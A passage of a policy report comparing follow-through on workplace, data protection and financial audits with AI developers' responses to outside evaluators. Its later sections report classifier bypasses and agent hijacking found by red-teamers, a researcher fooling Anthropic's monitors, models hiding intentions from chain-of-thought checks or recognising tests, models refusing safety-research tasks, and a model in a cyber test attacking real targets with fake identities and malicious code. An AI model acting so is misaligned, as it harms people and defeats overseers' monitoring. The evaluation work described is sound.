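A later study of federal inspections did not have this problem. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, had used a lottery to choose which of the country's most dangerous workplaces to inspect, and the study covered 13,251 of them from 2001 to 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, being chosen led to 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work over four years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it had chosen, and in those the reduction was 4%. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance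 about 7% of the time, slightly more than the 5% that researchers usually allow.

The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. It covers a longer period and probably also adjusts for OSHA's later inspections of 24% of the workplaces that were not chosen. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit was likely to help most. This would be harder in a voluntary programme, because those workplaces might refuse.

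The estimated 3% fall in injuries is weak evidence that inspections reduce them. It implies a 95% interval from roughly a 6% fall to a negligible rise, so a useful benefit remains quite likely. A study would need a narrow interval around zero to show that inspections have no effect.

The California study found no statistically significant effect of inspections on payroll or sales, but its payroll estimate is more precise. Inspections raised payroll by an estimated 0.5%, with an interval from −2% to 3%, which is good evidence against a large loss. The estimated effect on sales was an increase of 0.2%, but the interval ran from −8.4% to 8.8%, so the data are compatible with an 8% loss.

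It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's main inspection list. Inspections reduced cases involving time off, restricted duties or a job transfer by 20% in the first calendar year after the inspection cycle. Li and Singleton found no effect in later years or on other measures of injury. Their data came from the employers.

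### Inspections and consultations in Washington State

Washington State's annual studies compare compulsory inspections with consultations, the free advisory visits that employers request. *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023* (Foley, 2025) covers 17,999 employers with one location, the equivalent of at least five full-time workers, and no visit in the previous two years. In the 2022 financial year, 427 of them had an inspection and 101 had a consultation, including 12 that had both. The study measures how the rate of workers' compensation claims changed in the following year, allowing for each employer's size and earlier claims.

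The results differ between fixed sites, such as factories, and industries whose workers move around, such as construction and transport. The table also includes figures from Foley's *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2020-2021* (2023).

| Change in claims rate | 2020–21 | 2022–23 | Five-year average to 2023 | Average of annual studies since 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sites, no visit | +12.9% | +0.6% | −1.2% | −2.8% |
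| Fixed sites, inspection | −26.8% | −27.5% | −21.8% | −15.2% |
| Fixed sites, consultation | −40.4% | −31.9% | −21.3% | −12.6% |
| Other sites, no visit | +8.6% | +4.3% | −3.1% | −3.1% |
| Other sites, inspection | +32.7% | −5.1% | −6.8% | −9.4% |
| Other sites, consultation | +20.7% | −3.0% | +13.8% | +1.0% |

At fixed sites, claims fell almost as much after consultations, which employers had requested, as after inspections, which they had to accept. Over the whole period, claims fell by 12 percentage points more after inspections than at unvisited sites, and by 10 points more after consultations. At non-fixed sites, claims fell by 6 points more after inspections than at unvisited sites, but by 4 points less after consultations.

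The figures for mobile industries are very unstable, partly because the study included only 42 consultations there in 2022. If those employers had 20 workers each and two claims a year per 100 workers, they would expect about 17 claims a year, and chance alone would typically change that number by about a third from one year to the next. Five years of such data would still leave a typical error of about 15%, so the average rise of 13.8% is little reason to think that consultations do harm.

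Selection is a bigger problem for the fixed-site results. Employers that ask for advice may be keen to improve and might have had fewer injuries even without it. Others may ask after an unusually bad year, and their injuries would probably have fallen anyway. The same is true of inspections that follow an accident or complaint. About two-thirds of the 2022 inspections were unplanned, and complaints, referrals and serious injuries prompt most unplanned inspections.

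But planned inspections did about as well at fixed sites over five years, with an average fall of 22.7% compared with 20.6% for unplanned ones. Recovery from a bad year is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though the state also uses employers' claims records to plan inspections.

Washington has no specific rule on the hazards that cause musculoskeletal disorders, such as back strain, so inspectors should have more influence on other injuries. When Foley left out musculoskeletal claims, the five-year gap between inspected and unvisited employers grew from about 4 points to 16 in mobile industries, but only slightly at fixed sites. This supports the view that inspections themselves made a difference. For consultations at fixed sites, the gap shrank from 20 points to 12 with those claims left out. Consultants may be more useful on hazards that no rule covers, or the employers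 that invite them may be more attentive.

Combining several years gives a steadier but smaller estimate. In *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims*, Foley, Fan and colleagues (2012) pooled the data from 1999 to 2008. Inspections were associated with a 4% fall in claims for lost working time relative to uninspected workplaces. When the inspector cited the employer for a violation, claims for injuries other than musculoskeletal disorders fell by 20%. Foley and colleagues concluded only that consultations "may" have similar results.

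The annual studies can evaluate only about 15% of the state's visits, according to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Effectiveness of Compliance Activities*. The studies also do not compare employers that followed the consultant's advice with those that ignored it.

### Penalties and advice in the wider research

A review of 43 studies was much less favourable to consultation. In *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, Tompa, Kalcevich, Foley and colleagues (2016) found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that consultation has no effect on them, according to HR Reporter's *A recent study finds inspections that result in penalties for regulatory non-compliance*. They also found that inspections without penalties do not reduce injuries. Tompa's explanation is that busy managers tend to deal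 with a risk only once it has become a pressing problem, and a fine makes it one.

However, inspectors penalise employers when they find violations, so workplaces that are not penalised often had less to fix. Injuries might therefore fall further after inspections with a penalty, even if the penalty had no effect beyond that of the inspector's list of faults.

The finding about consultation is also less secure than "strong evidence" suggests. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, a later review with strict rules about study design, found only four completed primary studies of how information, guidance or consultation affects injuries, compared with 11 on inspections. A few small studies can easily miss a modest benefit.

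Reviewers have even disagreed about the effect of penalties. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (2013), a Cochrane review, called the effect of fines uncertain and rated the evidence as low or very low quality. Its search ended in January 2013, five months before the cut-off for Tompa's review, so the two teams probably differed more in how strictly they judged studies than in what the studies had found.

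The newest review suggests that inspections reduce injuries, but the size of the effect is uncertain. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined 12 studies and found 25% fewer injuries at inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 3 to 43%). The results varied far more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular programme. The average is also well above the estimates from the two studies that used random selection, which suggests that weaker designs exaggerate the benefit.

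Schubert and colleagues also describe two studies in which employers adopted more safety measures when managers had a consultation session after the inspection. Advice may therefore work best when added to enforcement. Whether advice alone reduces injuries remains uncertain.

Comparing members of a voluntary scheme with non-members would not show whether carrying out recommendations reduces harm. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs recognise employers with good safety records, and members have injury rates far below their industry's average. But Levine pointed out that a below-average rate is a condition of joining. If 100 ordinary employers adopted a useless safety method, some would have fewer injuries two years later by luck, and only those could join. Members' injury rates would then have improved, but not because of the method.

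### Symbolic compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea of symbolic compliance in her work on how American employers responded to civil rights law. Where the law is vague about what an organisation must do, the organisation can signal that it takes the law seriously by creating visible structures, such as a policy, a special office or a complaints procedure. Courts and regulators may come to accept these as proof of compliance, whether or not they change how the organisation treats people.

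If Edelman is right, implementation rates should be especially misleading when auditors recommend structures such as policies, training programmes and named responsibilities. Many of the ICO's recommendations are of this kind. Completion of the Department for Education's data protection course rose to 96.6%, but this does not show that staff handle data more carefully.

Some evidence from workplaces fits the theory. In interviews and similar studies covered by the Cochrane review, workers doubted that inspections were effective, partly because employers can fix violations temporarily to mislead the inspector. Schubert and colleagues cite a study in which companies that had broken safety rules in one American state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. These companies seem to have responded to the regulator that had caught them without becoming safer overall. In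 data protection, the recruitment company's practice had little connection to its rule, because it kept restarting its one-year limit on profiles.

The California study is the best evidence that the theory does not apply to every response. A new safety manual alone would not have reduced compensation claims, and Levine says inspections do not change employers' incentives to record those claims. Some employers must therefore have made real changes. Most workplace safety measures are also easier to check than fair treatment or careful use of data. An inspector can see whether a saw has a guard, so employers are less able to respond only symbolically.

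A visible structure, such as a written policy, may be a necessary first step towards changing practice. A police force can hardly train its staff to report data breaches before it has decided what they should report and to whom. If an auditor finds a new policy but no change in practice after six months, the organisation may have complied only symbolically, or it may not have finished the work. A later check of what staff do could show which.

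### The missing link in data protection and finance

The ICO's follow-up totals do not show whether organisations that completed their recommendations had fewer later breaches than those that did not, so its 57% completion rate for early 2026 does not show how many breaches the work prevented. Some completed recommendations plainly reduced a risk, such as the games companies' decision to switch off chat by default for children, but the ICO did not measure the effect on harm.

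Counting reported breaches could make good advice look harmful. The ICO often tells organisations to improve how staff recognise and report breaches, and an organisation that follows this advice will probably report more breaches. Workplace regulators have had the same problem. According to Levine, the injury rates reported by very large American factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few of them heavily for poor record-keeping.

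A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by using a waiting list. If more organisations volunteered than it could audit in a year, it could choose at random which to audit first and compare them with those still waiting. Complaints from the public, or the results of test requests for personal data, would be better measures than breaches that organisations report themselves. The comparison would cover only volunteers, but it would show whether auditing them does any good.

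In finance, the IMF's list of euro area reforms and the ECB's count of open measures also record actions, not their effect on bank failures. Failures are too rare to be a practical test of whether the advice works. If each of 100 banks had a 0.5% chance of failing in a year, about five would fail in a decade. Advice that halved the risk would prevent two or three of those failures, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Governments also rescue some banks that would otherwise fail.

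Researchers could instead track more common problems, such as bad loans or errors in financial reports. The small American banks that chose a full audit did better on both, but they may have been more careful from the start. A convincing study would have to compare similar banks that received the same recommendation, where some carried it out much earlier than others for reasons unrelated to how well they were run.

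## What AI developers have done with the findings of voluntary evaluations

AI developers publish little about how they respond to outside findings, but some of their fixes have been fast. In July 2025, US government testers worked with OpenAI to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. They found two, and OpenAI fixed both within one business day of hearing about them, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). By comparison, the ICO typically waited at least six months before asking a police force about its progress.

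### Who tests the models, and on what terms

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards agency. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST said at the time that the institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

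As of late 2026, neither UK AISI nor CAISI is a regulator, and neither can order a developer to change a model or delay its release, so their advice is non-binding. UK AISI says its security work with developers is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help the leading companies strengthen their systems. OpenAI wants the US government to lead the testing of the most advanced models through a stronger CAISI.

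Private evaluators also test models by agreement with developers. They include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. METR also reviews the safety reports that developers write about their own models. These reviews most resemble a conventional audit, because METR lists its criticisms and recommendations one by one.

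Evaluators often get access that an ordinary user or attacker would not have. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access, including live scores from the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content.

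Developers usually have some control over what private evaluators publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's account of one review before METR could release it. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from METR's 2026 reviews or veto their publication, though METR wants to end such vetoes.

METR has already obtained better terms for a larger project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The companies could decide which parts of their confidential evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also gave each company a private report. If those reports contained recommendations, outsiders can't tell whether the companies carried them out. The four companies volunteered, and none is Chinese,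 so their response may not be typical of the industry.

### Security flaws found in 2025

CAISI at first thought two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections got in the way. CAISI then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

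A company can fix this kind of fault quickly because it alone controls the software and can update it for every user at once, whereas a police force that wants to map its data needs help from every department. OpenAI also had an obvious commercial reason to hurry.

The fix would have been easy to verify. If an attack works half the time and nothing has changed, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 1,000. A retest would not rule out that a slightly different attack could still work. OpenAI's account does not mention a retest by CAISI. NIST later credited the evaluations with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' own accounts, so it evidently did not dispute them.

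UK AISI's work with OpenAI included retesting. From May 2025, the institute attacked the safeguards that stop people from using OpenAI's models to develop biological weapons. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and the testers attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Few of the regulators in other fields repeat the original test.

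UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI says it assessed them and decided what to do about each. Some led to changes in the product, others to better enforcement of its policies or further training of its classifiers. OpenAI does not say how many of the vulnerabilities it fully fixed, so an implementation rate can't be calculated.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still find universal attacks, which get past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests, but these now required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker and banned the account.

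Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers and made several changes in response to what they found:

- The testers got past the classifiers by adding false notes, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the content. Anthropic patched this.
- They also disguised harmful conversations in a way that defeated the standard detection methods. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking one example.
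- They built a system that automatically improved a weak attack until it worked universally. Anthropic was still using the results to improve its safeguards when it published its account in September 2025.

The redesign was probably worth much more than the patch. Anthropic does not say how many findings there were in total or how long they took to fix.

Both companies chose which examples to publish, and a finding that a developer had disputed or ignored would be unlikely to appear. These accounts are therefore good evidence that developers act on some findings, but they can't show how often.

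### OpenAI's response to 22 recommendations

The best record of what a developer did with outside advice concerns gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and OpenAI cannot withdraw it after release. Before releasing the model, OpenAI therefore trained versions of it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method.

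OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). These included nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent (75%) and two of the other 10 (20%). In the police audits, by contrast, the urgent work was apparently further behind than the rest.

METR (2025) published its own count, which covers only the 17 recommendations it had made:

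| Type of recommendation | Urgent: implemented | All: implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Reducing the risk | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

METR found that OpenAI had implemented eight of its recommendations (47%), but notes that OpenAI counted nine (53%). The extra one is probably the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR classified as partially addressed. In that recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for deciding when a model has "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model capable of serious harm. OpenAI lists a clarification of its criteria among the changes it made.

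METR thought OpenAI had provided only part of the explanation METR had asked for. OpenAI justified its use of ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, but it described the overall decision as "a holistic process" and gave no threshold. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them.

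METR counted one recommendation as implemented although it found only part of what it had asked for. It had asked for graphs showing how the model's biology and hacking results improve with more computation at the time of use. METR found these graphs for only one evaluation, while OpenAI says it added them for both subjects. If METR is right about what OpenAI published, a strict count would be seven of 17 recommendations implemented, or 41%.

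The two counts are also slightly inconsistent. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six of its own as urgent. That leaves five recommendations from the other reviewers, but six of OpenAI's 12 urgent ones still to account for. Two reviewers may have made the same recommendation and disagreed about its urgency.

#### Why OpenAI declined some of the advice

OpenAI published its reasons for declining three urgent recommendations:

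| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining |
|---|---|
| Give the model several attempts and use the best one in all evaluations | It had tried this in some tests and expected little more from repeating the rest |
| Stop using ProtocolQA to set thresholds, because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly | The test gave a unique warning signal, and broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release |
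| Adjust the scores of closed models to allow for questions they refuse to answer | Its closed models already answered nearly all the harmless substitute questions, so the comparison would reveal little |

OpenAI's published reasons for refusing recommendations are mostly technical disagreements. Countries with systemically important financial sectors also gave the IMF technical disagreement as their main reason for not carrying out its recommendations. METR says OpenAI explained its other refusals to the reviewers, but OpenAI did not publish those explanations.

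A developer may have good reason not to follow every recommendation, because recommendations can conflict. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to stop relying on ProtocolQA, while METR wanted it to make the ProtocolQA results more robust. OpenAI made the results more robust, and doing both would have made little sense.

The scope of the review also made a high completion rate easier to achieve. OpenAI told the reviewers to recommend only changes that it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Under the same rule, the ICO's auditors could not have recommended that a police force map all its data, and the force would have had a higher completion rate.

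The reviewers also could not address the largest decision, which was whether OpenAI should release the model. METR did not assess that question. Most of the changes improved OpenAI's evidence about how dangerous the model was but did not change the model itself. Better evidence can still matter. For example, an earlier version of the ProtocolQA test had overestimated how well models performed, and OpenAI reran all of them on a corrected version.

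METR checked OpenAI's work by reading the published research paper, which is adequate for a recommendation to add a graph or explain an assumption. It had also compared the paper with an earlier draft, but OpenAI considers such drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR says its conclusions did not change, but an outsider would still need that comparison to see how much the review had achieved.

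### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR classifies the issues it finds as "minor", "significant" if they make a claim less certain, or "critical" if they would make METR reject the main conclusion. It has found no critical issues, and Anthropic revised its reports to address some of the others before METR published the final versions of its reviews.

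| Subject and date of METR's review | Issues before revision | Issues after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, May 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

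The figures for October 2025 come from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Some of the 12 remaining issues were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11 of the original 23. In the second review, Anthropic resolved eight of 23 issues within six days of receiving METR's draft, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

All eight of those issues concerned the evidence or reasoning in Anthropic's report. Anthropic could resolve them by rewriting passages, without changing the model or its monitoring of the model, and a better argument about a model does not make the model safer. Bank regulators also corrected text during the Basel Committee's assessments, but they were correcting rules that banks have to follow.

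METR removed the two issues from the third review before Anthropic had changed its report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that it expected Anthropic to make the changes. One issue was important because Anthropic had reported that none of the 16 employees it surveyed believed Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, when one of them had never directly answered the question. METR also published its original review, which includes both issues, and METR (2026) advises readers to use that version. This is a sensible safeguard in case a developer does not make the expected changes.

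#### A correction that went beyond the wording

METR's questions have also uncovered a factual mistake. During the first review, Anthropic told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions in its chain of thought, the model may learn to leave them out without giving them up. This could affect the model's safety because Anthropic checks the chain of thought for such intentions. Anthropic revised parts of its report and later described publicly how it had dealt with the problem in several models.

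METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time it finished, it had interviewed only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The interview is a stronger check than reading the company's answers alone, but one employee may not know about a problem in another team.

#### Advice that METR had to repeat

METR keeps its recommendations separate from its list of issues and does not record what happened to each recommendation. It made nine in its March 2026 review. One was to expand the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% of its use to nearly all of it. This would require Anthropic to change what it does, which resolving most of the closed issues did not.

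Several of the nine resemble advice that METR had already given:

| METR's advice in October 2025 | Position in METR's March 2026 review |
|---|---|
| Test whether models can tell an evaluation from real use | Still METR's main reason for doubting Anthropic's alignment tests |
| Find ways to establish what highly capable models cannot do | Anthropic relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees |
| Check how well the monitors work | METR recommended trying to defeat them |
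| Make more predictions about models' performance in advance | METR found relatively few testable predictions |

Anthropic published its next report less than four months after METR's first review, so it may still have been working on some of this advice. But it had released a more capable model in the meantime. When an AI developer is slow to respond, its models can become more dangerous while the same weakness remains, whereas the risk stays much the same when a police force is slow to train its staff.

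In 2026, a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitors by spending weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort, according to METR (2026). METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's planning notes. The test apparently took place at about the time of the March review, so METR's recommendation may not have prompted it.

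#### Reviews after the release

Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident when METR finished its March review. METR (2026) says it would have been less confident in its conclusion without that evidence. In May, it wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A reviewer who has to decide before a release cannot know how the model will perform in public use.

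By May Anthropic also had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Advice about one model can still improve the next if the developer applies it there.

METR also did not review the sections on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Anthropic later disclosed that it had left its bioweapon filters off in conversations with contractors, 133 million of them according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It revised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low". METR might have missed the problem even if it had reviewed those sections, since Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk.

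Outside review of these reports is also optional. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested a review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

### Findings about how a model behaves

A developer can test a security fix by repeating the attack, but it is harder to show that a model has stopped behaving badly. UK AISI explains that tests for such behaviour have to establish both whether a model can misbehave and whether it will when it gets the opportunity.

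In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants at an AI company. They confirmed no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. Anthropic later reported that Opus 4.6 refused such tasks much less often. METR asked what had caused the improvement, and withdrew its objection after Anthropic explained privately. The public therefore doesn't know whether UK AISI's finding had anything to do with the improvement.

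#### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

A much more serious finding came from one of UK AISI's own tests. The institute had given several models the same cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data transfers. In ten of the runs, an AI agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet, and UK AISI (2026) counted 19 such actions. They included using fake online identities and trying to insert malicious code into a public software project, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

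UK AISI had its own mistakes to correct, because it had deliberately given the models internet access, switched off their cyber safeguards and not told them to stay offline. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute then began adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls to future tests, and searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour. The institute found no resulting harm, and the software developer had rejected the malicious code.

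Anthropic's response took longer. Its first statement, in early August, said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate AI agents safely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) described changes the company had made since this incident and several others in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic also planned to work with METR on an independent review, and in September it promised to make its own assessment of the records from UK AISI's test.

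A model that mistook real targets for part of an exercise would need a different correction from one that knew they were real and attacked anyway. Axios reports that in August UK AISI's researchers were still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

A fix would also be hard to confirm, because even repeating the original test is unreliable if a model can recognise it. Since October 2025, METR had been asking Anthropic to investigate models' ability to recognise tests.

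### Commitments are not recommendations

Developers have also made voluntary safety commitments, but keeping a commitment is different from carrying out a recommendation. A company chooses what to promise, usually in general terms and before anyone has found a fault, whereas an evaluator makes a recommendation after finding a particular weakness, which the company may not have known about or may not want to fix.

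Anthropic cites its work with UK AISI, CAISI and METR in an account of how it meets its voluntary commitments. A company could keep a promise to allow outside testing while ignoring everything the testers told it. A high score for keeping commitments would therefore be weak evidence that a company acts on advice, although a company that broke its own promises would give outsiders good reason to doubt that it acts on advice.

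The two government institutes and the main private evaluators do not appear to publish regular totals of the recommendations they have made and closed. The ICO's audits of AI recruitment tools, by contrast, included a count of the recommendations that companies had accepted. For frontier models, the nearest equivalent is the gpt-oss review, which covers only one OpenAI release. Its published counts stop in October 2025, and neither OpenAI nor METR has reported whether OpenAI used any of the remaining recommendations when it tested later models.

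## How voluntary AI evaluation could secure follow-through

An AI developer that lets outsiders test its model is in much the same position as a police force that agrees to a data protection audit. The developer can refuse, helps decide what the evaluators examine, and usually reports its own fixes. Voluntary AI evaluation can therefore have the same weaknesses as consensual audits. A developer that expects bad results may decline, the agreed scope may leave out the most important question, and a reported fix may not work.

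### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference between AI evaluations and police audits is timing, because a developer may have replaced its model by the time a follow-up is due. But each new release also gives evaluators a natural deadline, which police auditors lack.

Evaluators can check some fixes quickly. Repeating an attack on a model may take hours, while an auditor checking whether staff training has worked must wait for staff to take it. This advantage applies mostly to security flaws. Monitoring AI agents more closely inside the company takes staff, money and time, much like the work that police forces left unfinished.

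There are also very few developers. Six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX). Microsoft, which is developing its own models, did not sign, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). An average implementation rate for such a small group would not be very informative, because one company's most capable model could pose more danger than all the others. Tracking each company by name would be more useful, but the ICO's totals do not allow this.

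The small number of developers could also make their auditors less independent. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to work with an "independent external auditor" under the accord. An auditor with only six potential clients of this size would have a strong reason not to offend any of them. Researchers tested several changes on pollution auditors in Gujarat, including random assignment and payment from a central fund, and these two would be easy to organise for six companies.

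Many of the ICO's recommendations restated a legal duty, but few laws require what an AI evaluator recommends. If METR advises a developer to check whether its model can recognise when it is being tested, the developer can usually decline without breaking the law.

Finally, some findings are too dangerous to publish. Reporting that a police force has no training plan only embarrasses the force, but publishing a working attack on a model's safeguards against biological weapons could help a terrorist. The attack may stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the flaw, because it might work on another company's model.

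These differences make completion rates from other fields poor forecasts for AI. The reasons behind those rates probably transfer better, since AI companies are also likely to put off expensive changes and to think they have finished before they have.

### Ways to improve follow-through

Evaluators and developers could adopt all of the following measures by agreement except referral to a body with legal powers, which would depend on the law.

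#### Written replies and a short list of priorities

An evaluator could ask the developer to answer every finding in writing by a fixed date, stating what it will do or why it declines. The US Secretary of Transportation must similarly reply to NTSB recommendations within 90 days. Replies do not guarantee action, as the NTSB's long list of unacceptable responses shows.

A developer could also reply in cautious legal language, but if it publishes a written refusal, outsiders can still assess it. In the gpt-oss review, OpenAI published written refusals for only some of the recommendations it declined. The deadline should probably depend on the release date, since 90 days is too long if the model comes out in three weeks.

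Priority ratings seem to have worked in the same review, since OpenAI acted on most of the highly urgent recommendations and few of the others. One review can't show that the ratings caused this, and the urgent changes may have been easier to make. But trials with clinicians suggest that people respond better when feedback helps them choose what to do first.

Developers might treat any finding not labelled urgent as optional, and evaluators might respond by labelling everything urgent. A limit of, say, five urgent findings per evaluation would keep the label meaningful. Developers would still have to reply to the other findings, and the evaluator could raise a finding's priority if the problem became more dangerous.

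#### Publishing a count of open and closed items

California's public schedule shows readers where the State Auditor and an organisation disagree, but it is less clear whether publication makes organisations act faster. The case for a public count in AI therefore rests mainly on letting outsiders see what is happening, which they mostly can't do now.

The evaluator could report progress without revealing anything dangerous by publishing the number of findings at each level of urgency, how many it has confirmed as fixed, and how long the others have been open. Where readers need more detail, the California Legislature's AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), offers a possible rule. It allows a developer to remove information from its published safety documents to protect public safety, security or trade secrets. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far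 as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

A harder problem is that a public count could make more open developers look worse. A developer that gives evaluators two months and full access will probably have more findings against it than one that gives them two days. Publishing the length of the test and the level of access beside the count would help, as would comparing each company with its own earlier record. Some journalists would still rank companies by the number of unresolved findings, and some companies would limit access for that reason.

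#### Testing again before release

The ANAO's checks on Australian agencies showed why an organisation's claim that it has carried out a recommendation needs testing. Evaluators can test an AI company's fixes before a release, as UK AISI did by repeatedly attacking OpenAI's safeguards.

A few failed attacks prove little, however. Suppose that an attack fails *n* times in a row after a fix. The highest success rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, satisfies:

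(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large

After 100 failed attempts, the attack could still work about 3% of the time. At that rate, someone who tried it 1,000 times would succeed about 30 times. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker does not change the method, so a good retest would include variations on the original attack.

Developers may object that retesting delays a release while competitors go ahead. Evaluators could limit the delay by retesting only urgent items and starting as soon as each fix is ready. A more serious difficulty is that models can recognise tests and may behave differently during them, so evaluators checking fixes to a model's behaviour would also need records of how it acts in ordinary use.

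#### Reopening old items for new models

A fault that a developer fixes in one model can reappear in the next, which may be trained differently or have new tools. Slow work on a recommendation can also carry over from one model to the next, as it did with some of METR's advice to Anthropic. A register that treats each model separately would hide this delay.

At each release, the evaluator could rerun the earlier tests, many of which it could automate, and reopen an item only if the new model failed. Items about company procedures could stay closed unless the procedure had changed. Reopening every item each time would be unfair and would soon make the register unmanageable.

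#### Referring unfinished work to an authority

The evaluator could also agree in advance to report certain unfinished work to a body with legal powers. OSHA's free consultations already work this way for serious hazards. This is a useful model, though the evidence does not show how much the threat of referral adds to follow-through.

The objection is that developers with something to hide will refuse to be tested or will stop talking freely to evaluators. A narrow rule would reduce this risk. For example, the evaluator might refer only urgent findings that it had confirmed by testing and that were still unresolved when the developer released the model. Developers would know the rule before they agreed to be tested.

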